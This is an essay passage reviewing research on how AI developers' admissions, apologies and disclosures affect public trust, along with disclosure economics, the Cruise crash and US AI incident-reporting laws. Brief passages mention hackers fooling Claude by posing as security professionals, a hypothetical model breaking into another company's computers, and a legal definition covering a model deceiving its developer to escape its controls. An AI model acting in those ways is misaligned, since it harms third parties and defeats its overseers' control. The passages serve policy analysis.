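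An honest developer might therefore admit that it can't explain why its model gives a particular answer but deny that it gambled with the public, and then list the tests it ran and the results that would have stopped the release. None of these experiments tested such a mixed response, but it should suit both interpretations if the denial is true. If somebody proved that the developer had skipped those tests, people would probably judge it as they judged the accountant who lied about not knowing the tax code, and think it dishonest when they might otherwise have thought it only ignorant.

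## Experiments on AI companies and AI systems

Accountants, hospitals and statisticians differ from AI developers in ways that could change how people respond to an admission, so some researchers have run experiments about AI itself. Some invented a company and varied what it told the public about its AI, while others varied how a chatbot presented its answers. Most of these experiments measured how much people trusted the company or the chatbot, but few could check whether it deserved that trust.

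### Companies that explain their technology

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had 600 people in Singapore grade invented AI companies. Each company had five features, and each feature could be good, middling or bad. For example, a company might provide full, selective or no explanations of how its technology works. Participants graded 13 companies without knowing they were for practice, then graded 27 more.

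Full explanations raised a company's grade by 1.82 points compared with none, and selective explanations raised it by 0.87. A company gained 1.52 points if it had a vision of how its technology would benefit society and used customers' feedback, but only 0.14 if its technology was highly reliable. The paper doesn't give the endpoints of the grading scale, but a company with the bad version of every feature would get about 2.87, so full explanations would raise its grade by nearly two-thirds. When participants chose between two companies that were otherwise average, they trusted the one with full explanations over the one with the most reliable technology 80% of the time.

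The experiment doesn't show that people would forgive poor technology if the company were open about it, or that they would prefer a candid developer with faulty safeguards to a secretive one with good safeguards. "Reliability" here meant the range of conditions in which the technology worked. Even the least reliable products worked in ordinary conditions, and no company's product failed or hurt anyone.

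The phrase "provides no explanations" also doesn't distinguish a company that won't explain its technology from one that can't. Prissé and colleagues took their list of features from earlier research that defined transparency as how well a company understands its own technology, but varied only what the company shared. So participants probably imagined a company keeping secrets. A developer that explains what it can and admits that it doesn't understand the rest is closer to one that provides "selective explanations", although "selective" suggests the company chose what to leave out.

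Participants never saw an explanation, so the companies gained trust just because the description said they provided one. No developer of a large language model can truthfully claim to explain fully how its model works. If people responded to real companies in the same way, a developer that falsely made this claim would gain almost a full point of trust over one that honestly offered partial explanations. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected other people to evaluate the explanations and tell them whether to trust the technology. Trusting a company on that basis is reasonable only if somebody does evaluate the explanations.

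In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) came closer to a real admission by writing a full blog post for an invented developer, BrightPathAI. They showed it to 270 people in the United States and 275 in China. One version described the data behind the company's models, frankly discussed their known limitations, linked to user forums, and set out an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The other praised the product in vague, promotional language. Participants then rated how ready they were to use the company's AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

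The detailed post raised readiness by about 0.7 points in the United States and 1.4 in China, according to the paper's estimates. The Chinese participants weren't a representative sample, so the difference between the countries may mean little. Among Americans, the overall gain combined two opposing effects. People found the detailed post more informative and the company more accountable, and the researchers' model linked these perceptions to greater readiness. But after accounting for these perceptions, the detailed post lowered readiness by 0.31 points. Something in it apparently put Americans off. The limitations are an obvious possibility, but the two posts differed in too many ways for the experiment to identify the cause.

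Readiness also differs from trust. The questions included whether people understood what the product was for and had the skills to benefit from it, and a detailed post could improve those answers without making anyone trust the company more. As in the vaccine experiments, the comparison was with vague reassurance, so part of the gain may have come from vagueness lowering readiness rather than detail raising it. Because BrightPathAI had no product, nobody can say whether the extra readiness was justified.

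### When a company's AI does harm

In *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, Choi (2024) told 532 American adults about Hexxa, an invented company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. Hexxa used AI but did not appear to develop it. In one version of its statement, Hexxa denied ever using the tool to evaluate candidates. In another, it made an excuse, saying the results didn't reflect its values and that it hadn't meant to discriminate. In the third, it admitted the problem and promised to find a solution. Choi also varied how much care the statement expressed for the people affected. The most caring version included plans to prevent the problem from happening again.

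Participants rated Hexxa's reputation from 1 to 7 before they heard about the tool and again after they read its response.

| Response | Before | After, no caring language | After, a little | After, a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 4.18 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 4.05 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

Apologising worked best overall, as it did for the accountant who didn't know the tax code. People may have seen a biased tool as a failure of competence, since few companies set out to build one. But without caring language, the difference between apology and denial could have been due to chance. Caring language made no difference to a denial, perhaps because a company that denies using the tool has no reason to sympathise with its victims.

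The strangest result is that people thought better of Hexxa after it apologized for a recruiting tool that discriminated against women than they had before learning of the discrimination. Averaged over all levels of caring language, the company's reputation rose from 4.02 to 5.02. People had known almost nothing about Hexxa at first, so a decent apology may have been their first real evidence of its character. But a company with no intention of fixing the tool could have made the same promise, so the increase in trust probably made people's view of Hexxa less accurate.

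PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes what appears to be a separate study by Choi, also about a recruiting tool biased towards men. In that study, an excuse worked about as well as an apology, and denial was the least effective response. In the dissertation, an excuse was clearly worse than an apology and not detectably better than a denial. So it is unclear whether an excuse helps, but denial did badly in both studies, unlike in the Swedish experiment on bribery.

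For *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 Americans a news story about the failure of an invented airline's chatbot. Each version blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. In every version, the airline then blamed the customers for misusing the chatbot, and in half of the versions it also expressed empathy for them.

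When the story had blamed someone other than the customers, the airline's reputation averaged 3.46 out of 7 without empathy and 4.29 with it. The airline scored almost the same (4.28) when the story agreed that customers were to blame, so empathy eliminated the penalty for contradicting the news. The kind words contained no evidence about who had caused the failure. If the news story was right, they increased trust in an airline that was wrongly blaming its customers. The researchers didn't test an apology, so the experiment can't show whether accepting responsibility would have worked better.

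An AI developer could shift the blame in the same way, for example by attributing a break-in to users who manipulated the model. That explanation is sometimes true, as it was when hackers fooled Claude by posing as security professionals. But in a smaller study by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, 58 people read a report that offered all four explanations, and they could not agree on who was responsible. When the cause is this unclear, a developer has a lot of freedom to choose the explanation that suits it.

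De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people blame a company more for an AI failure if it had overstated what its AI could do. This seems fair, because the company also misled its customers. It also gives developers a reason to state a model's limits at release. De Freitas adds that after one AI system fails, people lose trust in other AI systems as well. That wider distrust is warranted if the failure comes from a problem its rivals share, such as nobody yet being able to read a model's internal workings, but not if one company skipped a test.

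### Chatbots that express doubt

Researchers can check whether a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" improves people's judgement, because its answers are either right or wrong. However, this is a much smaller admission than a developer saying "we do not understand our models".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some of them, half of the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could also follow the search engine's links or look up the answer elsewhere.

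When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people became less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. They still followed the system too often when it was wrong, but less often than people who saw no doubts. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects that could have been due to chance. If the same holds for executives, Amodei's "we do not understand" may make people more cautious than Altman's "no one fully understands", but the experiment did not ask people to judge a company.

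The expressions of doubt brought people's trust closer to the system's actual accuracy, but partly because the system was so inaccurate. The researchers added the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. The doubts helped by making people rely less on a system that did no better than a coin toss. Suppose someone who looks up an answer herself is right 70% of the time. If a doubt leads her to do that instead of following a system that is right 50% of the time, her chance of being correct rises by 20 percentage points. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same doubt would lower her chance by 25 points.

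A good system has to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues on a chatbot that recommended music. Accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. But Kim, Liao and colleagues also cite research in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. If a chatbot hedges at random, people learn to ignore its hedges or to distrust correct answers.

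An AI system can express doubt about a claim, but it can also remove the claim or make it vaguer. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers to questions about biographies. The answers came in five versions. One highlighted the parts that were less likely to be true, and another highlighted the parts that were more likely to be true. A third removed the doubtful parts and marked the gaps. A fourth made them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". The fifth was unchanged.

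People trusted the AI more when it removed or blurred the doubtful parts than when it pointed them out, and they thought the answers were just as good. Some of this extra trust may have been earned rather than gained by concealment, because human checkers had decided which facts were doubtful, so removing those facts made the answers more accurate. People would have been right to trust the improved answers more, but wrong to conclude that the underlying model was reliable, because it still made the same mistakes before the researchers edited its answers. A commercial chatbot would have to identify its own doubtful statements, and would probably miss some and delete others that were true.

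The result does not support hiding a developer's failures. A chatbot that deletes a false sentence keeps the user from believing it, but a developer that deletes a failed test from a system card leaves the fault in the model and removes the warning to users.

Do and Geyer also report earlier findings that fit much of the research on companies. In one experiment, people trusted an AI system more when it gave information about its reasoning and less when it gave information about its uncertainty. In another, explaining the grading procedure helped preserve trust among people who received a lower grade than they had expected. People may therefore accept bad news more readily if it comes with an explanation of the process behind it. Developers can provide one by describing how they train and test a model.

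### Disclaimers and apologies

Many chatbots carry a standard warning that their answers may be wrong. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that such warnings can backfire, because some people take them as a sign that the system is honest and aware of its limits. Todkar had 52 people rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI that had no disclaimer, one at the top, or one at the end.

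The idea is plausible, since an admission could raise trust in a company in the same way, but the evidence for it is weak. It consists of participants' comments, such as one person's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem to know its limitations. The disclaimer's position didn't significantly affect how much people said it influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold, so the question was probably a poor measure. Todkar doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer or measure whether people's confidence matched the accuracy of the passages. The study therefore can't show whether disclaimers raised or lowered trust, and it can't show that they cause overconfidence, despite its subtitle.

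Chatbots also apologise often. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a bare "I'm sorry", one that expressed empathy, and one that explained the mistake. In the three conversations, the chatbot apologised for suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems, inventing an academic reference, and giving the wrong time for a reservation.

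People generally preferred the apology with an explanation, but they preferred the empathetic one when the chatbot had shown bias, and had no clear favourite when it had invented a reference. In every case the chatbot then corrected its mistake, so the study doesn't show whether a good apology would make people forgive a chatbot that kept failing.

The study measured which apology people preferred. It didn't measure whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards or whether that trust was justified, so it can't show whether an apology made their trust more accurate. An explanation could easily make it less accurate. Even developers often can't trace a model's mistakes, so a chatbot's fluent explanation of its own mistake may be only a plausible guess. Users who prefer explanations would then be favouring the chatbot for seeming to understand itself. A developer could gain undeserved trust in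 the same way by giving a neat cause for an incident before it has finished investigating.

Earlier research on robots, which Ashktorab and colleagues summarise, suggests that trust also depends on what a machine blames for its errors. Robots that blamed a fault in their own parts kept more trust than robots that shifted the blame. In another study, humanlike machines did better when they blamed themselves, while machine-like ones did better when they blamed their surroundings. Robots that apologised and offered a plan to fix the error also seemed more capable. An AI company consists of people, so it is probably closer to the humanlike machines. The research therefore gives it a reason to accept responsibility for its model's behaviour and say what it will change.

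### An experiment on admitting ignorance

None of these studies tested trust in a developer that admits it does not understand its own model. The developer in Xu and Dong's experiment discussed its product's limitations, and the companies in Prissé's experiment differed in how much they explained, but neither experiment included a company that wanted to explain its model and couldn't.

To fill this gap, researchers could show people a fictional developer's announcement of a new model and vary only how well the developer says it understands the model.

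| Message | What the developer says |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing about how well it understands the model |
| Reassurance | "We understand how our model works." |
| Refusal | "We do not disclose how our model works." |
| Bare admission | "We do not understand how our model works." |
| Bounded admission | The same sentence, followed by what it can and can't explain, the tests it ran, and the results that would have stopped the release |

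Comparing the refusal with the bare admission would show whether people respond differently to a company that won't explain and one that can't. Comparing the bare admission with silence would show how much trust the company loses by raising the subject, and the bounded admission would show whether details reduce that loss. Participants should rate the company's honesty and competence separately, along with their trust in the model and in the AI industry. A week later, the researchers could tell all participants that the model had broken into another company's computers and ask the same questions again, to test whether the earlier admission protects trust once something goes wrong.

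These ratings would still measure only how much people trust the developer. To measure warranted trust, the researchers also need to vary how trustworthy the developer is, following the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Half of the participants could be assigned a developer whose safety claims are true 90% of the time, and the other half one whose claims are true 60% of the time. Everyone would read ten claims, each with a short report on the evidence, which would be stronger for the more reliable developer. They would then estimate how many of the developer's claims are true. They would earn a bonus for relying on true claims and lose money for relying on false ones.

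Suppose that people who read the reassurance expect 85% of either developer's claims to hold. Their estimate is 5 points too low for the better developer and 25 points too high for the worse one, an average error of 15 points. Now suppose that people who read the bounded admission look at the evidence more carefully, and expect 80% from the better developer and 65% from the worse. Their average error is 7.5 points. Average trust has fallen from 85% to 72.5%, which is all an ordinary survey would show, but trust is now more accurate and depends more on whether the developer deserves it.

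The admission could also fail this test. If it lowered people's estimates to 60% for both developers, they would be right about the worse one but underestimate the better one by 30 points. Their average error would be 15 points, the same as after the reassurance, and they would be no better at telling the developers apart.

To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in trust between two messages, the researchers would need about 400 people for each message, or 2,000 in total. They would need more to detect whether a message makes people better at telling the two developers apart. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran a survey experiment on news about AI at nearly this scale, with a nationally representative American panel of 1,491 people.

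The experiment would be unavoidably limited because the researchers would assign the messages at random. An admission would therefore not indicate which developer was more trustworthy, whereas a real developer's decision to admit uncertainty or failure can be evidence of its honesty.

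## What developers gain and lose by disclosing

An experimenter can assign admissions at random, but a real developer chooses whether to make one, based partly on what it expects to gain. If silence looked bad enough, even a selfish company would publish its worst test results. Two economists argued in 1981 that this should happen in a market where sellers can prove their claims.

### Why silence should unravel

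Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a game between a buyer and a salesman who knows more about the product. The salesman can report or conceal any piece of data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached much the same result for sellers who know how good their products are.

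Suppose five AI developers have run the same safety test, which gives scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each got a different score. Customers know this, but they see only the scores that developers publish. If nobody publishes, customers rate every developer at the average, 3. The developers that scored 4 and 5 would be rated higher if they published, so they do. Customers can then work out that the remaining developers scored 1, 2 and 3, and rate each of them at 2. The developer that scored 3 now publishes, which lowers the average of the unpublished scores to 1.5, so the developer that scored 2 publishes as well. Only the developer that scored 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers know its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

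Vagueness doesn't help the seller. If a developer says it scored "at least 2", customers treat its score as 2, because it would have said "at least 3" if that were true. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that anything the seller withholds is very unfavourable. If AI customers behaved like this, developers would have a selfish reason to publish poor results, and the public could safely treat a missing result as a bad one.

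Milgrom states that the result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding something. Otherwise the seller can report only the data that help its case. For example, a developer could run twenty safety tests and publish the best eight, and a reader who doesn't know there were twenty would have no reason to ask about the other twelve.

### Why developers can stay silent

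In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out that investors often can't tell whether a manager has any news to withhold. AI customers likewise may not know whether a developer that reports no test results ran a test.

Suppose there are ten developers. Five took a test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the other five never took it but would have scored 3 on average. If the developers that scored 1 and 2 stay silent, customers see seven silent companies with an average of about 2.6 ((5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7). The developer that scored 3 does better by publishing, but those that scored 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish them from the untested companies, so unravelling stops before every tested developer has disclosed.

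More developers disclose when testing is more common. Suppose there are fifty developers, all but five have taken the test, and nine have each score. If only the untested developers and those that scored 1 stay silent, the silent group would average about 1.7, so developers that scored 2 publish. A law that made every developer run the test could therefore lead developers to publish most of the bad results, even if it didn't require them to, provided that customers knew about the law and drew the right conclusion from silence.

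Developers may also prefer not to run a test at all. A company that could test in secret would always want to, since it could publish a good result and hide a bad one. But if an employee might leak the bad result, or a court might demand it, the company may be safer not running the test. It could then honestly admit that it doesn't know what the test would show, but it would have chosen not to find out.

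Customers may not be suspicious enough of a company's silence, even when they know it has the information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and another had to guess it. Players disclosed good news but tended to withhold bad news. Many guessers assumed that withheld news was better than it was. On average, the players who withheld information accurately predicted how others would guess.

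The guessers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. This is worrying for AI because chatbot users almost never learn what a missing safety test would have found, so they have little chance to become more sceptical. People who read unlabelled evidence about eye protection were similarly trusting.

Publishing also has drawbacks, such as taking up lawyers' time, helping rivals or prompting a lawsuit. In the example with five developers, suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 0.6 points. The developer that scored 3 still publishes, because it gains a full point over the 2 it would get for staying silent. The developer that scored 2 stays silent, because publishing would gain it only half a point over the 1.5 it gets for silence. As the drawbacks grow, higher-scoring developers also stay silent, so customers can conclude less from silence.

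The best companies sometimes keep quiet too. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research by Benjamin Bederson and colleagues, who found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while relatively good restaurants did, to stand out from worse ones. A famous restaurant may feel that displaying a hygiene certificate would only suggest someone had doubted its kitchen, and a leading AI developer could think the same about publishing its safety tests. But keeping quiet would be a mistake for the developer if its customers had good reason for doubt.

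### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling also requires customers to be able to tell a true score from a false one. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled what economists now call cheap talk, statements that carry no direct penalty and that the listener can't verify. If customers can't check the scores and all five developers want to seem as safe as possible, all five will claim a 5, and customers will learn nothing.

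Cheap talk can still convey something if both sides want nearly the same outcome. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and its developer wants customers to think it is 10 points safer than it is, but no more, because customers who rely on it too heavily will have accidents and leave. Exact claims won't work, since customers would subtract 10 points from any number and the developer would add 10 more to compensate. In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, the developer can credibly convey only whether the model's safety is above or below 30.

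The line falls at 30 because a developer whose model is exactly that safe, and which would like customers to believe 40, has no reason to prefer either statement. If it says "not very safe", customers assume 15, the average of everything from 0 to 30. If it says "fairly safe", they assume 65, the average of 30 to 100. Both are 25 points away from 40. Below 30, a developer does better to say "not very safe", and above 30 it does better to say "fairly safe". If developers wanted customers to overestimate safety by 25 points or more, no statement would convey anything.

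People who can't check a developer's account should expect it to be imprecise. They can believe more of it if their mistakes would also hurt the developer, for example because it has to pay for the harm its model does.

A developer could admit its commercial interest in its claims to help readers discount them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who could examine it closely. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if this incentive was kept secret and about $24 if it was disclosed to the estimators.

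Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, disclosure raised advisers' earnings and lowered estimators'. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers might have exaggerated more to counteract the expected discount, as in the cheap-talk model, or because they felt that a warning gave them moral permission to mislead.

An AI company has a reputation to protect, so it may be less tempted to give biased advice than someone who spends an afternoon advising people about a jar of coins. Disclosure also works better when the adviser can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A developer can't stop having an interest in selling its own model, but it can let somebody else choose and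 run the safety tests. A statement like "we have an incentive to understate this risk" is useful if it leads the developer to arrange outside testing, but could do harm if it becomes a substitute for that testing.

### Six audiences for one statement

Customers, investors, recruits, regulators, courts and the public all read the same disclosure, and each may reward or punish the developer for it differently.

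Customers are most likely to reward a company for disclosing good news about what its model can do. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. They point out that capability results help a company sell its model, while risk results could help someone sue it. Business customers may want broader disclosure. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which perhaps ask harder questions before signing a contract than people do before using a free chatbot.

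Investors want to know about anything that could cost them money, and a company that hides a failure can expect a lawsuit and a lower share price if they find out. But pressure from investors gives a company little reason to discuss harm that would fall mostly on other people. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that when companies can choose which risks to report, they favour those that affect their own finances.

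Candour probably helps a developer recruit and keep researchers who care about safety. These researchers see the internal evidence, so a company that misleads the public also has to ask its staff to go along with it. The same candour could put off engineers who would rather not work for a company that keeps talking about disaster. These effects are plausible, but much harder to measure than lawsuits or sales.

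Fear of regulators and courts makes companies cautious about disclosing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting incidents. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if courts couldn't obtain them. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, which is worse than keeping a secret because nobody can later discover what the firm never wrote down.

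American aviation offers a way around this. Since 1975, airline staff have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. American railroads copied the scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

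The public may want developers to act as well as speak. In August 2026, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked 1,000 US adults about pausing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. A pause would increase their trust in AI companies, said 51%, though only 18% said it would do so a lot. The poll was online and didn't recruit people at random, and people are often wrong about what would change their minds. But a pause would be a large sacrifice for the companies, so it would be better evidence of good faith than another statement of concern.

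Bond and Zeng argue that silence is safest for a company that is unsure what its audience prefers. The computing power used to train a model is an example. An investor may see a large number as a sign of strength, an environmental campaigner as waste, and a legislator as a reason to regulate. Because there is no agreement on whether a high or low number is better, customers can't infer bad news from silence, and unravelling can't begin.

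In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), the data scientist Hannah Ritchie asks AI companies to publish how much computing power they used. She quotes Altman's wish for OpenAI to be "extremely transparent" and Amodei's statement that "the public deserves to know what is going on". She also notes that the companies already know the figure, so they can't plead ignorance as they can about a model's inner workings. In the 2025 index, both OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine questions about computing. The companies may have a commercial reason to withhold the figure, since rivals could learn something from it, but then it would be more accurate to say they can't share it than to say they don't know it.

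### The price Cruise paid

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. They knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. The firm also described Cruise's attitude towards regulators as adversarial. Staff had concentrated on correcting reports that blamed the taxi for the original collision, which another driver had caused.

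On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. Within two months its chief executive had resigned and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The fines included $112,500 to a second state agency, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, after Cruise left the dragging out of its initial crash reports to that regulator.

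Withholding facts did not cause all of this. The department might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, and General Motors blamed the cost of expanding the business and growing competition for its decision to give up. But staying silent was a bad risk even for a company that cared only about itself. The officials were almost certain to find out, because a video existed and other agencies and journalists were asking about the crash. Cruise also had a good defence for the original collision, and leaving out the dragging gave people a reason to doubt the true part of its account.

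The Cruise case is a weaker warning to AI developers than it first seems. California could take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending a permit, but the state's law on frontier AI relies on fines, and fines the size of those in the Cruise case would hardly affect a large developer. Many AI failures also happen on the developer's own computers, with no injured pedestrian and perhaps no video.

### What companies disclose in practice

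The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in the newest edition, published in December 2025. Most of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both of the last two editions scored lower in the second. The falls ranged from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, with Anthropic losing 5, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. If unravelling worked for AI, scores should rise over time as each company's openness put pressure on the next.

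Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Wan's team replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept nine unchanged, and raised the standard for several others. But participation also fell. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the index in 2024 and seven in 2025, although the team contacted more companies the second time. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, stopped publishing in 2025 how much computing power and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

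IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that neither competition nor the law makes openness impossible, but IBM had less to lose than the leading developers. It said the model it was scored on cost about $10 million in total, so details of how IBM built it were presumably worth less to rivals. Other developers also don't seem to have suffered for disclosing less than IBM. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see no reward for a very high one.

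The overall score doesn't show that a developer can be fairly open about its model's dangers while keeping secret how it made the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. OpenAI and Anthropic did both, yet revealed almost nothing about their data and computing. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate, and it covers models from the first half of 2025 that newer ones have since replaced.

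Most companies that use AI say much less. Saeri's team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the team estimated that share at 62%, plus or minus 8 points. Acknowledging a risk was a modest admission, since a company got credit for recognising that the risk existed even if it didn't describe any response.

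Companies also didn't concentrate on the most serious risks. Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts and found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. Among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

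Laws and policies on discrimination are well established, so a company can mention the problem alongside a list of what it already does about it. Misalignment is harder to mention without admitting that nobody has a complete solution. That would explain the gap, though the study didn't test it. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because their shares weren't publicly traded when the team chose it. Both discuss misalignment often, so the figure of two in 13 describes large technology conglomerates better than it does the companies whose admissions started this debate.

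Saeri and colleagues think that companies that disclose AI risks get little credit and may even attract criticism, because so few others disclose them. They also note that outsiders can't tell a silent company that manages its risks well from one that doesn't manage them at all. Dye identified this problem, where silence doesn't count against any one company because most companies say nothing.

Just Capital, an organisation that rates companies on issues the American public cares about, found similarly little disclosure in the United States. It checked 1,002 large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for nine kinds of disclosure. It found that 498 made none of them and another 244 made only one. The most common disclosure, made by 26%, was that the board oversees AI, and 119 companies disclosed only that. Only 10% had a policy on responsible AI that explicitly addressed preventing harm,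 deception or manipulation. Technology companies did better, but 31% of them still made none of the nine disclosures.

Some of these companies may have had little to disclose. Construction firms averaged 0.28 disclosures out of nine and technology companies 2.04, which probably reflects how much AI they use as well as how open they are. The scoring was deliberately generous, so the missing disclosures are more striking than the ones companies made. None of the nine items requires a company to admit a failure or say what it doesn't know, so Salesforce, the only company with all nine, could have earned them without doing either.

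### How the law changes the sums

There is some evidence that laws requiring companies to disclose information also change how they behave. Wei and Heim cite research by Aniket Kesari, who found that consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Saeri and colleagues describe a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Both rules required only disclosure, which made bad behaviour harder to hide.

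Three American states have passed laws that apply this approach to the largest AI developers.

| Law | What it adds | What it leaves to the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | What the framework promises; whether an event meets the definition of an incident |
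| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | When it knows enough to conclude that an incident has happened |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | What it promises in its framework; much of what it records for an auditor to read |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. California's definition covers a catastrophe, and also the theft or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer is usually the first to decide whether the risk has increased that much. If its model breaks into another company's computers and nobody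 is injured, the developer could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

A law that mostly counts injuries will miss most of what safety researchers want to know. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI is similar, such a law leaves out the near misses, which are much more common and could show how to prevent the next accident.

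Companies have exploited unclear or narrow definitions before. When the American road safety regulator didn't specify which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers gave it confusing answers or denied that the defects had anything to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for those defects. Some states' laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

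New York's shorter deadline gives a developer less time to prepare a flattering account and to find out what happened. Three days after a break-in, the developer's staff may not know how the model got out or what else it did. A developer that fears punishment for an error might then report as little as possible. Wei and Heim suggest letting companies submit an early report and correct it later. Developers could then more safely state what they don't yet know, as calibrated disclosure requires in the first days after an incident.

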